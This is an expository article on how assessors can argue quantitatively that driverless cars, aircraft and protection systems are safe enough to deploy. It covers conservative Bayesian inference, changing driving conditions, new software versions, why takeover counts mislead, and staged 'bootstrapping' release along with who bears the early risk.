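A failure can help the safety argument, because a system that fails once and then succeeds cannot have perfectly correlated results. A very long run of later successes can then bring confidence close to 100%, and the run must be longer still if two failures came in a row. This works only if the assessor began with more confidence in the engineering goal than in positive correlation. Otherwise, one isolated failure leaves the worst-case confidence at zero permanently.

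Salako and Zhao have shown that an assessor can replace the assumption of independence with a weaker one. In their model, each result depends only on the one before, and the strength of that dependence never changes. They acknowledge that this leaves out bad weather that returns every winter and software updates that add or remove faults. An assessor may well be able to defend a doubt of 0.2% for a reactor protection system that resets itself between rare demands. The same figure would be much harder to defend for successive miles driven by one car through the same storm.

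### When the mix of conditions changes

Counting every test mile alike hides differences between driving conditions. Suppose a car drives 275 million test miles without a fatal accident, none of them in fog, and fog will later make up 1% of its driving. If its fatal accident rate in fog is 10⁻⁶ per mile, fog adds 10⁻⁸ per mile to its overall rate. This added risk is about equal to the overall fatal accident rate of human drivers, and the tests could not have detected it.

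Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, proposes keeping a separate accident rate for each driving condition. The overall rate is the average of these rates, weighted by the share of miles driven in each condition. The assessor is uncertain about both the shares and the rates and updates both after a test.

Popov's example has five driving conditions and invented accident rates, far higher than those of any car on sale. Five identical cars each drive 100 miles without an accident. The prior for the share of driving in each condition works like a record of 100 earlier miles, with 10, 10, 40, 30 and 10 miles in the five conditions. The test adds 500 miles to this record.

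| Condition | Test miles | Expected share of driving, before and after | Expected accidents per mile, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 10%, 22.8% | 0.0066, 0.0047 |
| 2 | 123 | 10%, 22.2% | 0.0025, 0.0022 |
| 3 | 109 | 40%, 24.8% | 0.0013, 0.0012 |
| 4 | 76 | 30%, 17.7% | 0.0020, 0.0019 |
| 5 | 65 | 10%, 12.5% | 0.0025, 0.0021 |

After 500 miles without an accident, the expected accident rate falls in every condition, but the expected overall rate rises from about 0.0023 to about 0.0025 per mile. The overall rate rises because the cars drove far more in condition 1, the most dangerous, than expected under the prior, which increases the expected share of future driving in that condition. If the share for each condition stays at its original value, the same test lowers the overall rate to about 0.0020.

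Whether the test miles should change the shares depends on who chose the routes. If the five cars were taxis going wherever passengers asked, their trips are evidence about future trips, and an assessor should worry if a quarter of them involve the worst roads. If engineers sent the cars to the worst roads to look for faults, the mix of roads reflects only what the engineers wanted to test, and updating the shares would penalise the company for testing on the roads where testing matters most.

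The method would also reward testing only in the safest condition. If the cars had driven all 500 miles in condition 3, the safest, the expected rate would halve, from 0.0023 to 0.0012. With the shares held fixed, it would fall only to 0.0022. For planned tests, 0.0022 is the right answer, because the assessor has learned nothing about the other four conditions.

Even for ordinary trips, the update probably gives the new miles too much weight. It treats each mile as an independent draw from the five conditions, but a mile of motorway usually follows another, so 500 miles may amount to only a few dozen separate observations of where people drive. The prior was also weak. If it had been equivalent to 10,000 miles instead of 100, the overall rate would have been about 0.0020 with or without the update. Popov mentions models of how a car moves from one condition to the next as a possible improvement.

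Popov also compared the method with CBI and with an ordinary Bayesian calculation that uses one rate for all miles. CBI gave 53.6% confidence that the overall rate was below 0.002, and 92.6% that it was below 0.003. These two figures cannot be right, because the ordinary calculation gave 91.2% for 0.003, and CBI takes the worst case over many priors, including the one used in that calculation, so it cannot give a higher confidence. Popov had combined the prior confidence in 0.002 and in 0.003 with an engineering goal of 0.001. The last column below gives the recalculated worst case for an assessor who states the prior confidence in all three bounds.

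| Bound on accidents per mile | Confidence before the test | After it, one rate for all miles | After it, Popov's method | After it, CBI recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.8% | 5.4% | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| 0.002 | 41.2% | 56.0% | 36.1% | 45.4% |
| 0.003 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 76.3% | 86.2% |

Popov's main conclusion still holds after the correction. CBI can be more optimistic than a method that separates driving conditions, because CBI's guarantee holds only within the single-rate model. In this example, however, the difference comes from updating the shares. If the shares stay fixed, the expected rate falls to about 0.0020 and Popov's method gives more than 50% confidence in a bound of 0.002. CBI is then again the more cautious method.

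Popov also objects that CBI overreacts to accidents. With two accidents in the 500 miles, the expected rate under Popov's method rises moderately, to 0.0032, while CBI's worst-case confidence in a rate below 0.001 drops from 2.8% to about one in a million. A first fatal accident has the same harsh effect in the driverless-car example.

The strongest reason to keep separate records for each condition is that an assessor can then reuse the results when the car's mix of driving conditions changes. With Popov's prior rates, a car that does 10% of its driving in condition 1 and 40% in condition 3 has an expected 0.0023 accidents per mile. Swapping the two shares raises the figure to 0.0039. An assessor who has only the total mileage cannot make this adjustment and may have to start again in each new place. Separate records also help the assessor see which conditions need more testing.

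Keeping a separate record for each condition also leaves less test data for each one. Popov assumes that safe miles in one condition are no evidence about another, which is too strict if the same faults can cause accidents in several conditions. Using one rate for all miles goes to the opposite extreme and counts a safe mile on a dry motorway fully as evidence about snow. The right weight is probably somewhere in between, but choosing it requires data on miles and accidents in each condition, which Popov could not find in public.

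### A new version or a new city

A company that has tested one version of a car will want to use that record as evidence when it releases the next version or takes the same car to another city. Zhao and colleagues extended CBI to this case. The assessor has the usual prior confidence θ that the old version meets the engineering goal, and a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old. The assessor assumes nothing else about how the two fatal accident rates are related.

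As in the single-version case, the worst prior reduces to a few points. It divides the probability among three possibilities.

| Old version | New version | Probability | With θ = 90% and φ = 99% | With θ = 90% and φ = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the engineering goal | At the engineering goal | θ + φ − 1 | 89% | 70% |
| Just worse than the required bound | Just worse than the required bound | 1 − θ | 10% | 10% |
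| At the floor, almost perfect | Just worse than the required bound | 1 − φ | 1% | 20% |

After n₁ miles in the old version and n₂ in the new one, all without a fatal accident, the odds that the new version is within the bound p are, to a close approximation,

c / (1 − c) = (θ + φ − 1)e^(−ε(n₁ + n₂)) / [(1 − θ)e^(−p(n₁ + n₂)) + (1 − φ)e^(−pn₂)].

Old and new miles are both evidence against the possibility that both versions are bad, but only new miles are evidence against the possibility that the old version was excellent and the new one is not. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse can rule out this second possibility and add the old and new miles together. If φ is no higher than 1 − θ, the worst-case confidence is zero regardless of the record.

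Zhao and colleagues used the same goal and floor as before, with a prior confidence of 90%. The claim is that, with 95% confidence, the new version is at least as safe as a human driver, meaning its pfm is at most 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. At one point they state the claim as 100 times safer than humans, but their calculation uses the human rate. The old version has just met the human-rate claim after 69 million fatality-free miles. If confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one is 99%, the new version must drive about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own. If that confidence is 80%, Zhao and colleagues report around 170 million, and their formula gives 177 million.

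The second result exceeds the 69 million miles the old version needed starting from nothing. Zhao and colleagues explain that the old version had 90% prior confidence in its own engineering goal, while the new version has only a comparison with the old one, which guarantees at most 70%. If the evidence for the goal applies equally to the new version, for example because both have the same verified safety subsystem, the assessor can use it directly and assess the new version by itself. If it does not, the new version's required mileage should not be compared with the 69 million.

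The table extends the calculation to other mileages.

| Fatality-free miles in the old version | Miles needed in the new one, φ = 99% | Miles needed in the new one, φ = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | 19 million | 177 million |
| 400 million | 0 | 161 million |
| 10 billion | 0 | 258 million |
| 100 billion | 867 million | 1.17 billion |

With 80% confidence, the old record saves at most a sixth of the new testing, at a length of about 360 million miles. With 99% confidence, an old record of 93 million miles is enough, as far as this claim is concerned, to release the new version without any fatality-free miles of its own.

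Very long records without a fatal accident then start to count against the new version. In 10 billion miles, a car at the engineering goal would average about one fatal accident and have a 34% chance of none, while an almost perfect car would be nearly certain to have none. A record with none therefore makes it more likely that the old version was almost perfect, and in the worst prior an almost perfect old version always comes with a bad new one. Eventually every 99 extra miles in the old version add about one mile to the new version's test. No driverless fleet has come near the 14 billion miles at which this begins to matter with 99% confidence, so for fatal accidents the problem is theoretical for now.

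An assessor could avoid it by justifying another belief, such as a limit on how much worse an update could make a nearly perfect car. Later research has added such beliefs. Salako and Muhammad describe work that combines miles driven before a change with prior confidence that the system has no faults, which strengthens the claim when few miles have been driven since the change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues weight the earlier miles by their relevance to the new setting. If each old mile counted as a quarter of a new one, 40 million old miles would count as 10 million new ones. The assessor then has to defend the weight, which may be no easier than defending φ.

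The conclusion depends heavily on the difference between 80% and 99%, and few developers could justify the higher figure. Under the formula for a developer's record, 99% would require 98 earlier updates, none of them worse than the version it replaced. Nobody can compare fatal accident rates precisely enough to confirm this for even one update. Simulation and regression tests, which repeat situations that earlier versions handled correctly, can find many mistakes, but retraining a learned component may still reduce the share of hazards that the safety subsystem catches.

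### Why fewer takeovers do not show that a car is safer

During road tests, a human driver usually sits behind the wheel and takes control if something goes wrong. Companies call this a disengagement. Takeovers are far more common than serious crashes, so their rate shows a trend long before the crash rate does. Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's takeover data and found that the models, once corrected for their past errors, predicted later takeovers well. They consider such predictions useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe.

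Their main reason is that a takeover depends on the human as well as the car. A nervous driver may take over when there is no danger, or because the ride is uncomfortable. An inattentive one may miss a real danger that passes without harm. As the car improves, the driver has less to do, trusts it more and pays less attention, so the driver's error rate changes as the car's falls.

Suppose a car creates ten dangerous situations in 10,000 miles and the driver takes over in nine of them. After an update, it creates five over the same distance, but the driver has relaxed and takes over in 70% of them. Takeovers have fallen from 9 to 3.5, a drop of more than 60%, but dangerous situations without a takeover have risen from 1 to 1.5. A company that publishes its takeover rate also has a reason to discourage drivers from taking over, which would lower the rate and make the tests more dangerous.

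Even with a cleaner count, the reliability of the latest version would remain uncertain. An update, like a repair, can make the system worse, and a growth model's predictions cannot reflect the change until failures occur. Zhao and colleagues would accept a prediction from such a model as a prior for CBI if the data covered truly hazardous events and the model's past predictions made with 99% confidence had been right about 99% of the time. Researchers have rarely checked growth models at such high confidence levels.

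California long required companies to report takeovers, but it has been moving to other measures. Companies logged more than 9 million test miles there in the year to November 2025, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The takeover reports did not cover cars operating under deployment permits, and the DMV proposed replacing the reports with measures closer to real safety events, including police notices for traffic violations. It updated its rules on 28 April 2026 (California State Assembly hearing paper, 2026). According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the new measures include system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, and companies must also report their mileage.

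The mileage requirement is a clear improvement, because a crash rate can't be calculated without mileage. Measuring hard braking removes the dependence on a test driver's judgement, but it misses cases where the car fails to detect a pedestrian and so doesn't brake.

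## Starting operation before the full claim is supported

Much of the evidence for an ultra-high reliability claim can come only from operation, so the system has to start operating before that evidence exists. Companies and regulators usually start on a small scale. A bound on the failure rate is of limited help to them because it is meant to protect a whole fleet for its whole life. A regulator deciding whether to authorise ten cars for six months needs to know how likely those cars are to get through the six months without a failure. In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini recommends switching to this question because people ultimately care about the number of accidents.

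### The chance of getting through the next stretch

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, answered the question for a system that may have no dangerous faults. The assessor states only the probability that it has none, called the probability of perfection and written here as P₀. The system is faulty with probability 1 − P₀, and the assessor makes no claim about how unreliable it would then be.

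Suppose for a moment that a faulty system would have a known pfd of q. It would get through n demands with probability u = (1 − q)ⁿ, and through n + m demands with probability (1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ, which equals u^(1+m/n). A fault-free system gets through any number. After n demands without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives the chance of m more as

(P₀ + (1 − P₀)u^(1+m/n)) / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)u).

Nobody knows q, so the assessor uses whichever u between 0 and 1 makes this chance lowest. Spreading the doubt over many pfds cannot make it lower. If u is the average chance that a faulty system passes the first n demands, its average chance of passing all n + m is at least u^(1+m/n), with equality when all the doubt is on one pfd. This holds because the average of a power above 1 is never less than the power of the average, a step Strigini and Povyakalo prove with Hölder's inequality.

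When P₀ is 90% and m equals n, the worst u is about 0.49, or a pfd of about 0.7/n. As in the earlier worst case for the next demand, the most damaging pfd is intermediate. The result depends only on P₀ and the ratio of m to n. The table's last column gives the corresponding figures for the flat prior described earlier.

| Next stretch, compared with the clean record | P₀ = 50% | P₀ = 90% | P₀ = 99% | Flat prior |
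|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth as long | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.96% | 91% |
| Equally long | 82.8% | 97.4% | 99.7% | 50% |
| 10 times as long | 59.6% | 92.7% | 99.3% | 9% |
| 100 times as long | 51.6% | 90.5% | 99.1% | 1% |

The chance that the system survives never drops below P₀ over any number of future demands, because a fault-free system never fails. This makes a large difference for long-lived systems. To be 90% sure that a system will survive 10,000 demands, an assessor who relies on a bound must show a pfd of about 10⁻⁵, which takes 300,000 failure-free demands by the rule of three. A P₀ of 90% gives the same assurance with no testing. For a protection system that will face only 100 demands in its life, the same P₀ and 1,000 failure-free tests give a 99.6% chance of surviving them all.

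Strigini and Povyakalo did not expect regulators or the public to accept P₀ alone. For example, if avionics software has a 10% chance of being faulty and would then fail on 1% of flights, the risk on the first flight is one in a thousand. Testing is needed to show that even a faulty version would be fairly reliable. They also warn against filling in the missing part of the prior with a uniform distribution. With a P₀ of 90% and 1,000 demands without failure, the uniform distribution gives about a 0.006% chance of a failure in the next 1,000 demands, while the worst-case prior gives 2.6%.

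### What one failure does to the argument

A single failure rules out a pfd of zero. All the probability then moves to the faulty case, about which the assessor has said nothing, and the worst-case chance of surviving any further operation drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as an advantage, because engineers also abandon the original argument when a supposedly faultless product fails. The engineers either withdraw the product and repair the fault, which creates a new product with a new prior, or show that the failure had another cause or that the fault is tolerably rare.

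An assessor who states more prior beliefs can recover some confidence after a failure. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, the assessor assigns a 90% probability to the system being fault-free, 9% to a pfd of up to 10⁻⁶ and 0.9% to a pfd between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. After one failure, a long run of successes can raise the worst-case probability of handling the next 10,000 demands without failure to at most 90.5%. If the last range instead extends to 10⁻³, the maximum is 0.0045%.

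A system that meets its requirement can also fail. One whose pfd is exactly 10⁻⁸ has about a 10% chance of failing in its first 10 million demands and about a 50% chance of failing in its first 70 million. A large fleet of acceptable cars will therefore eventually have accidents, so the argument covers only the early part of such a fleet's life.

### Growing a fleet on its own record

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turned this result into a method for staged release. "Bootstrapping" means that a little confidence permits a little operation, which, if it goes well, justifies further operation. The paper's "confidence horizon" is the amount of future use that a clean record supports, expressed as a multiple of past use. The table gives the P₀ needed for several multiples.

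| Horizon, as a multiple of the clean record | P₀ for 90% confidence | P₀ for 95% | P₀ for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

The assessor must start with almost all the confidence the claim requires if the horizon is long, but the operating record provides much of that confidence if the horizon is short.

Suppose a company runs one vehicle for a year without a mishap, and P₀ is 90%. That year supports five more vehicle-years with 94% confidence. If those also pass without a mishap, the six vehicle-years support thirty more. Each stage multiplies the total by six, so five stages take it from one vehicle-year to 7,776. If the assessor's 90% is justified, the chance that a design fault causes a mishap at some stage is at most 10%, however many stages there are, so the 6% risks do not accumulate from stage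 to stage.

A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster than a fixed one. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total use rises with the square of time. A record of t years that supports k times as much future use then lasts for another h years, where

(t + h)² = (k + 1)t², so h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t.

With k at 5, a year of clean operation supports about another year and a half of operation instead of five years. Raising production shortens the horizon further. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, quadrupling production after five years cuts the horizon from 7.2 years to 4.5, and the horizon takes three more years to recover.

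Another example is an autonomous vehicle for a closed site such as a mine. Five vehicles run for two years without failure, giving 120 vehicle-months of evidence. The assessor's P₀ of 92% again allows a multiple of five, so this evidence supports 600 more vehicle-months, enough for ten years if the fleet stays at five. Once production adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet will use up those 600 vehicle-months in about ten months. Building three a month for the first year keeps the supported period above 15 months. A manager can therefore choose a growth rate that leaves time to react.

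The method assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes, and that early trips are a fair sample of later ones. A single test car cannot visit every region where the fleet will drive, and each new software version may be worse than the one before. Bishop and colleagues think these assumptions are realistic for the mine but much harder to satisfy on public roads.

Their road-car example uses 80% confidence that the driving system's accident rate is below 10⁻⁸ per kilometre, which they describe as near the average for human drivers, because they do not expect anyone to claim that the system is fault-free. That rate is close enough to zero to be treated as zero for the first 100 vehicle-months of testing. The company can run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third and still be 90% confident of no mishap. If those 13 vehicle-months pass without a mishap, they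 support 39 more, or about four months for nine cars.

That claim is very weak by the standard of human driving. At 10,000 kilometres a month, 39 vehicle-months is about 240,000 miles, a distance American drivers would have a 99.7% chance of covering without a fatal accident. If "mishap" means a fatal accident, the method allows a worst-case risk about 40 times the human risk. The actual risk may be far lower, but the operating record is still too short to establish that.

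### The risk that remains at the start

In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini argue that the risk in early operation depends mainly on the chance that the safety claim is wrong. If assessors are 99% sure that an aircraft type's probability of catastrophic failure is at most 10⁻⁹ per flight, and certain that it is no worse than 10⁻³, the worst-case probability for the first flight is about 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times the claimed figure. Tightening the claim to 10⁻¹² would not change this unless the assessors also became more confident in it.

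With the same beliefs, the CBI method gives a worst-case figure of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ after 1,000 failure-free flights and 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ after 10,000. The figure approaches 10⁻⁹ only after a few million. Early passengers therefore fly with much less assurance than later ones, even if the aircraft is equally safe throughout.

A second, more modest claim can lower the initial risk. Strigini (2025) considers 90% confidence in a probability of 10⁻⁷ per mission, with the remaining 10% at 10⁻², for an average of about 10⁻³. Safety analyses often contain facts that would support a fallback claim, such as 10⁻⁴, even if the main claim were false. If the fallback claim has a 90% chance of being true when the main claim is false, the average drops to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Developers rarely write such claims down because they are unnecessary if the main claim is correct.

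A system can still be very bad after expensive verification. Besides Ariane 5, Bishop and colleagues (2022) cite early Space Shuttle software that had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

### Why aircraft certification may have worked

Regulators expect no catastrophic failure in the entire life of an aircraft type, which *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights. Flight tests before certification might provide a thousand. Yet regulators have certified many types based on good development practice and those few flights, and most have proved safe.

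*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed bootstrapping as the explanation. The aviation standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 62 for software two levels lower. On this account, meeting the extra objectives raises P₀. The flight tests then only have to support the first six months of service with a small number of aircraft, and each failure-free period supports the next.

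The numbers are plausible. An aircraft that flies 3,300 hours a year in 90-minute flights makes about 1,100 flights in six months. With P₀ at 90%, a thousand test flights without failure give 92.7% confidence that the next 10,000 will also be free of failure, which is enough for nine aircraft to fly for six months. If the total of about 11,000 flights then doubled every six months, it would reach 10⁸ about seven years after the type entered service, and the worst-case confidence in getting through each doubling without failure would be 97.4%. For comparison, the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights by the time Rushby and colleagues wrote.

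Bloomfield and Rushby say that, with a prior confidence of 95%, n hours without failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. The formula gives a probability of 96.4%. They suggest that 10,000 hours of testing might be adequate with staged release, whereas a direct demonstration would take a billion hours. Rushby describes the result on SRI's *assurance cases* page as "the best explanation we have for how assurance actually works".

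It is still a hypothesis. Rushby and colleagues proposed to test it by asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a given set of objectives might ever fail because of a fault those objectives should have prevented. They also wanted to count the systems in service that had never failed this way. Such data would show whether a P₀ of 90% or 99% is realistic. Without them, the theory shows only that belief in certification could be rational, not that certification caused the good record, which redundant equipment and skilled crews may partly explain.

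The Boeing 737 MAX shows that P₀ has to account for faults in the requirements as well as in their implementation. Its software correctly implemented unsafe requirements, so for this purpose it was faulty. The first crash, in October 2018, should have ended any argument based on fault-free operation. Regulators let the type keep flying and grounded it worldwide only after a second crash killed 157 people in March 2019.

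### Driverless services and learned components

Driverless taxi companies also expand in stages, from test drivers to empty cars to paying passengers, and from one city to the next. At its recent pace, Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles every three months, which increases its total by a little under a fifth. Its record includes at least one fatal crash, in which its car was stopped at a red light. Suppose that no fault in Waymo's software has yet killed anyone. An assessor who gives even odds that such faults cause deaths at a negligible rate could then be about 95% confident that they will cause none in the next 50 million miles. American drivers would have roughly a 58% chance of covering that distance without a fatal accident, although their rate counts deaths from every cause.

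This claim is much stronger than the one for nine test cars because the record is over a thousand times longer. It still needs a reason for the even odds and an argument that each software version is no more dangerous than the last. California's new mileage reports should help a regulator check such claims.

The main difficulty in applying the aviation account to a learned driver is the source of P₀. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby base justified confidence on near-complete understanding of how a system works and what its hazards are. They limit that paper mainly to conventional systems and leave machine learning to separate work. In that work, their dependability perspective relies on conventionally built guards to protect against a learned component. They later similarly argue for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". The prior confidence therefore has to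 be in the whole guarded system.

Their 2026 method for quantifying confidence in an assurance argument could help an assessor derive that figure, but it cannot make up for missing evidence. The earlier list of doubts about a guarded car included a 2% doubt about hazards the guard cannot catch, and gave a prior confidence of 90%. If that doubt were 42%, the prior confidence would be 50%. If we treat meeting the engineering goal as close enough to being fault-free, the chance of repeating a clean record would then drop from 97.4% to 82.8%. Bishop and colleagues think a simple monitor in a mine or factory could plausibly be fault-free. On public roads, they say, dangerous situations can be too complex for simple detection, and a car that stops whenever it is unsure would be too slow to sell.

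### Who bears the early risk

Staged release uses real operation to find out whether a system is safe, so it exposes people to risk while the answer is uncertain. Passengers may have agreed to this, but pedestrians and other drivers have not, and the evidence mostly benefits the company and later users. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the risk to early adopters, along with Koopman's criticism of bootstrapping, and reply with the British principle that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). ALARP requires a developer to keep reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This is a fair test of the developer's effort, but it does not settle whether the remaining risk is tolerable or whether the people who bear it should have a say.

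One defence of starting early is that delay also causes deaths. Strigini cites a RAND study by Kalra and Groves (2017), which estimated that introducing cars that cut deaths by 10% would save more lives over 30 years than waiting for cars that cut deaths by 90%. Strigini adds that the public may dislike a change that moves risk from some people to others and takes control away from them. The estimate also assumes that the early cars are 10% safer, which nobody knows at the time of release.

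When evidence falls short of the requirement, Littlewood and Strigini see three honest choices: operating the system with limited confidence, not operating it, or setting a less strict requirement for the start of its life. Openly setting a weaker target makes the decision a political one about acceptable risk. They think this is right because the alternative is to claim more than the technical evidence can prove. A government could, for example, publicly accept 90% confidence that there will be no fatal accident in the first year.

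Few governments would want to admit that a system is operating before its full safety claim is supported. Strigini (2023) observes that people may accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents, yet feel uneasy about uncertainty over the probability itself. Strigini also wonders whether the usual pretence that a certified system meets its target has some social value, perhaps by making the approval process harder to corrupt. Strict rules about who sets the prior are a better response to that concern than hiding the uncertainty from the people the system puts at risk.

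Limiting how much a system operates at first reduces the harm if the safety claim is wrong. Suppose a new airliner would crash once in a thousand flights. A fleet of 1,000, each making six flights a day, would have about six crashes a day. A fleet of ten would have one about every 17 days, which would give investigators a chance to ground the remaining aircraft before another crash. A regulator can also restrict operation to certain speeds, weather and routes, though the evidence collected then applies only to those conditions.

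Such limits work only if someone recognises the first serious failure and acts on it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, about three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The 737 MAX flew for more than four months after its first crash before it was grounded. Bloomfield and Rushby cite both withdrawals. A rule agreed before release, requiring operation to stop until the company has explained the failure, would make delay less likely. The company would bear more of the cost of being wrong, as it already does with groundings and recalls.

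Starting small does not protect people if the first failure would be intolerable. One reactor can cause a major accident, so running one before building ten does little to limit the harm. Before operation, Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good development and for independent checks, including statistical testing. The plant's other layers of protection keep the reliability required of each system modest. If a developer can neither provide such layers nor keep the first stage small enough that a failure would be tolerable, the remaining choice is not to deploy the system.
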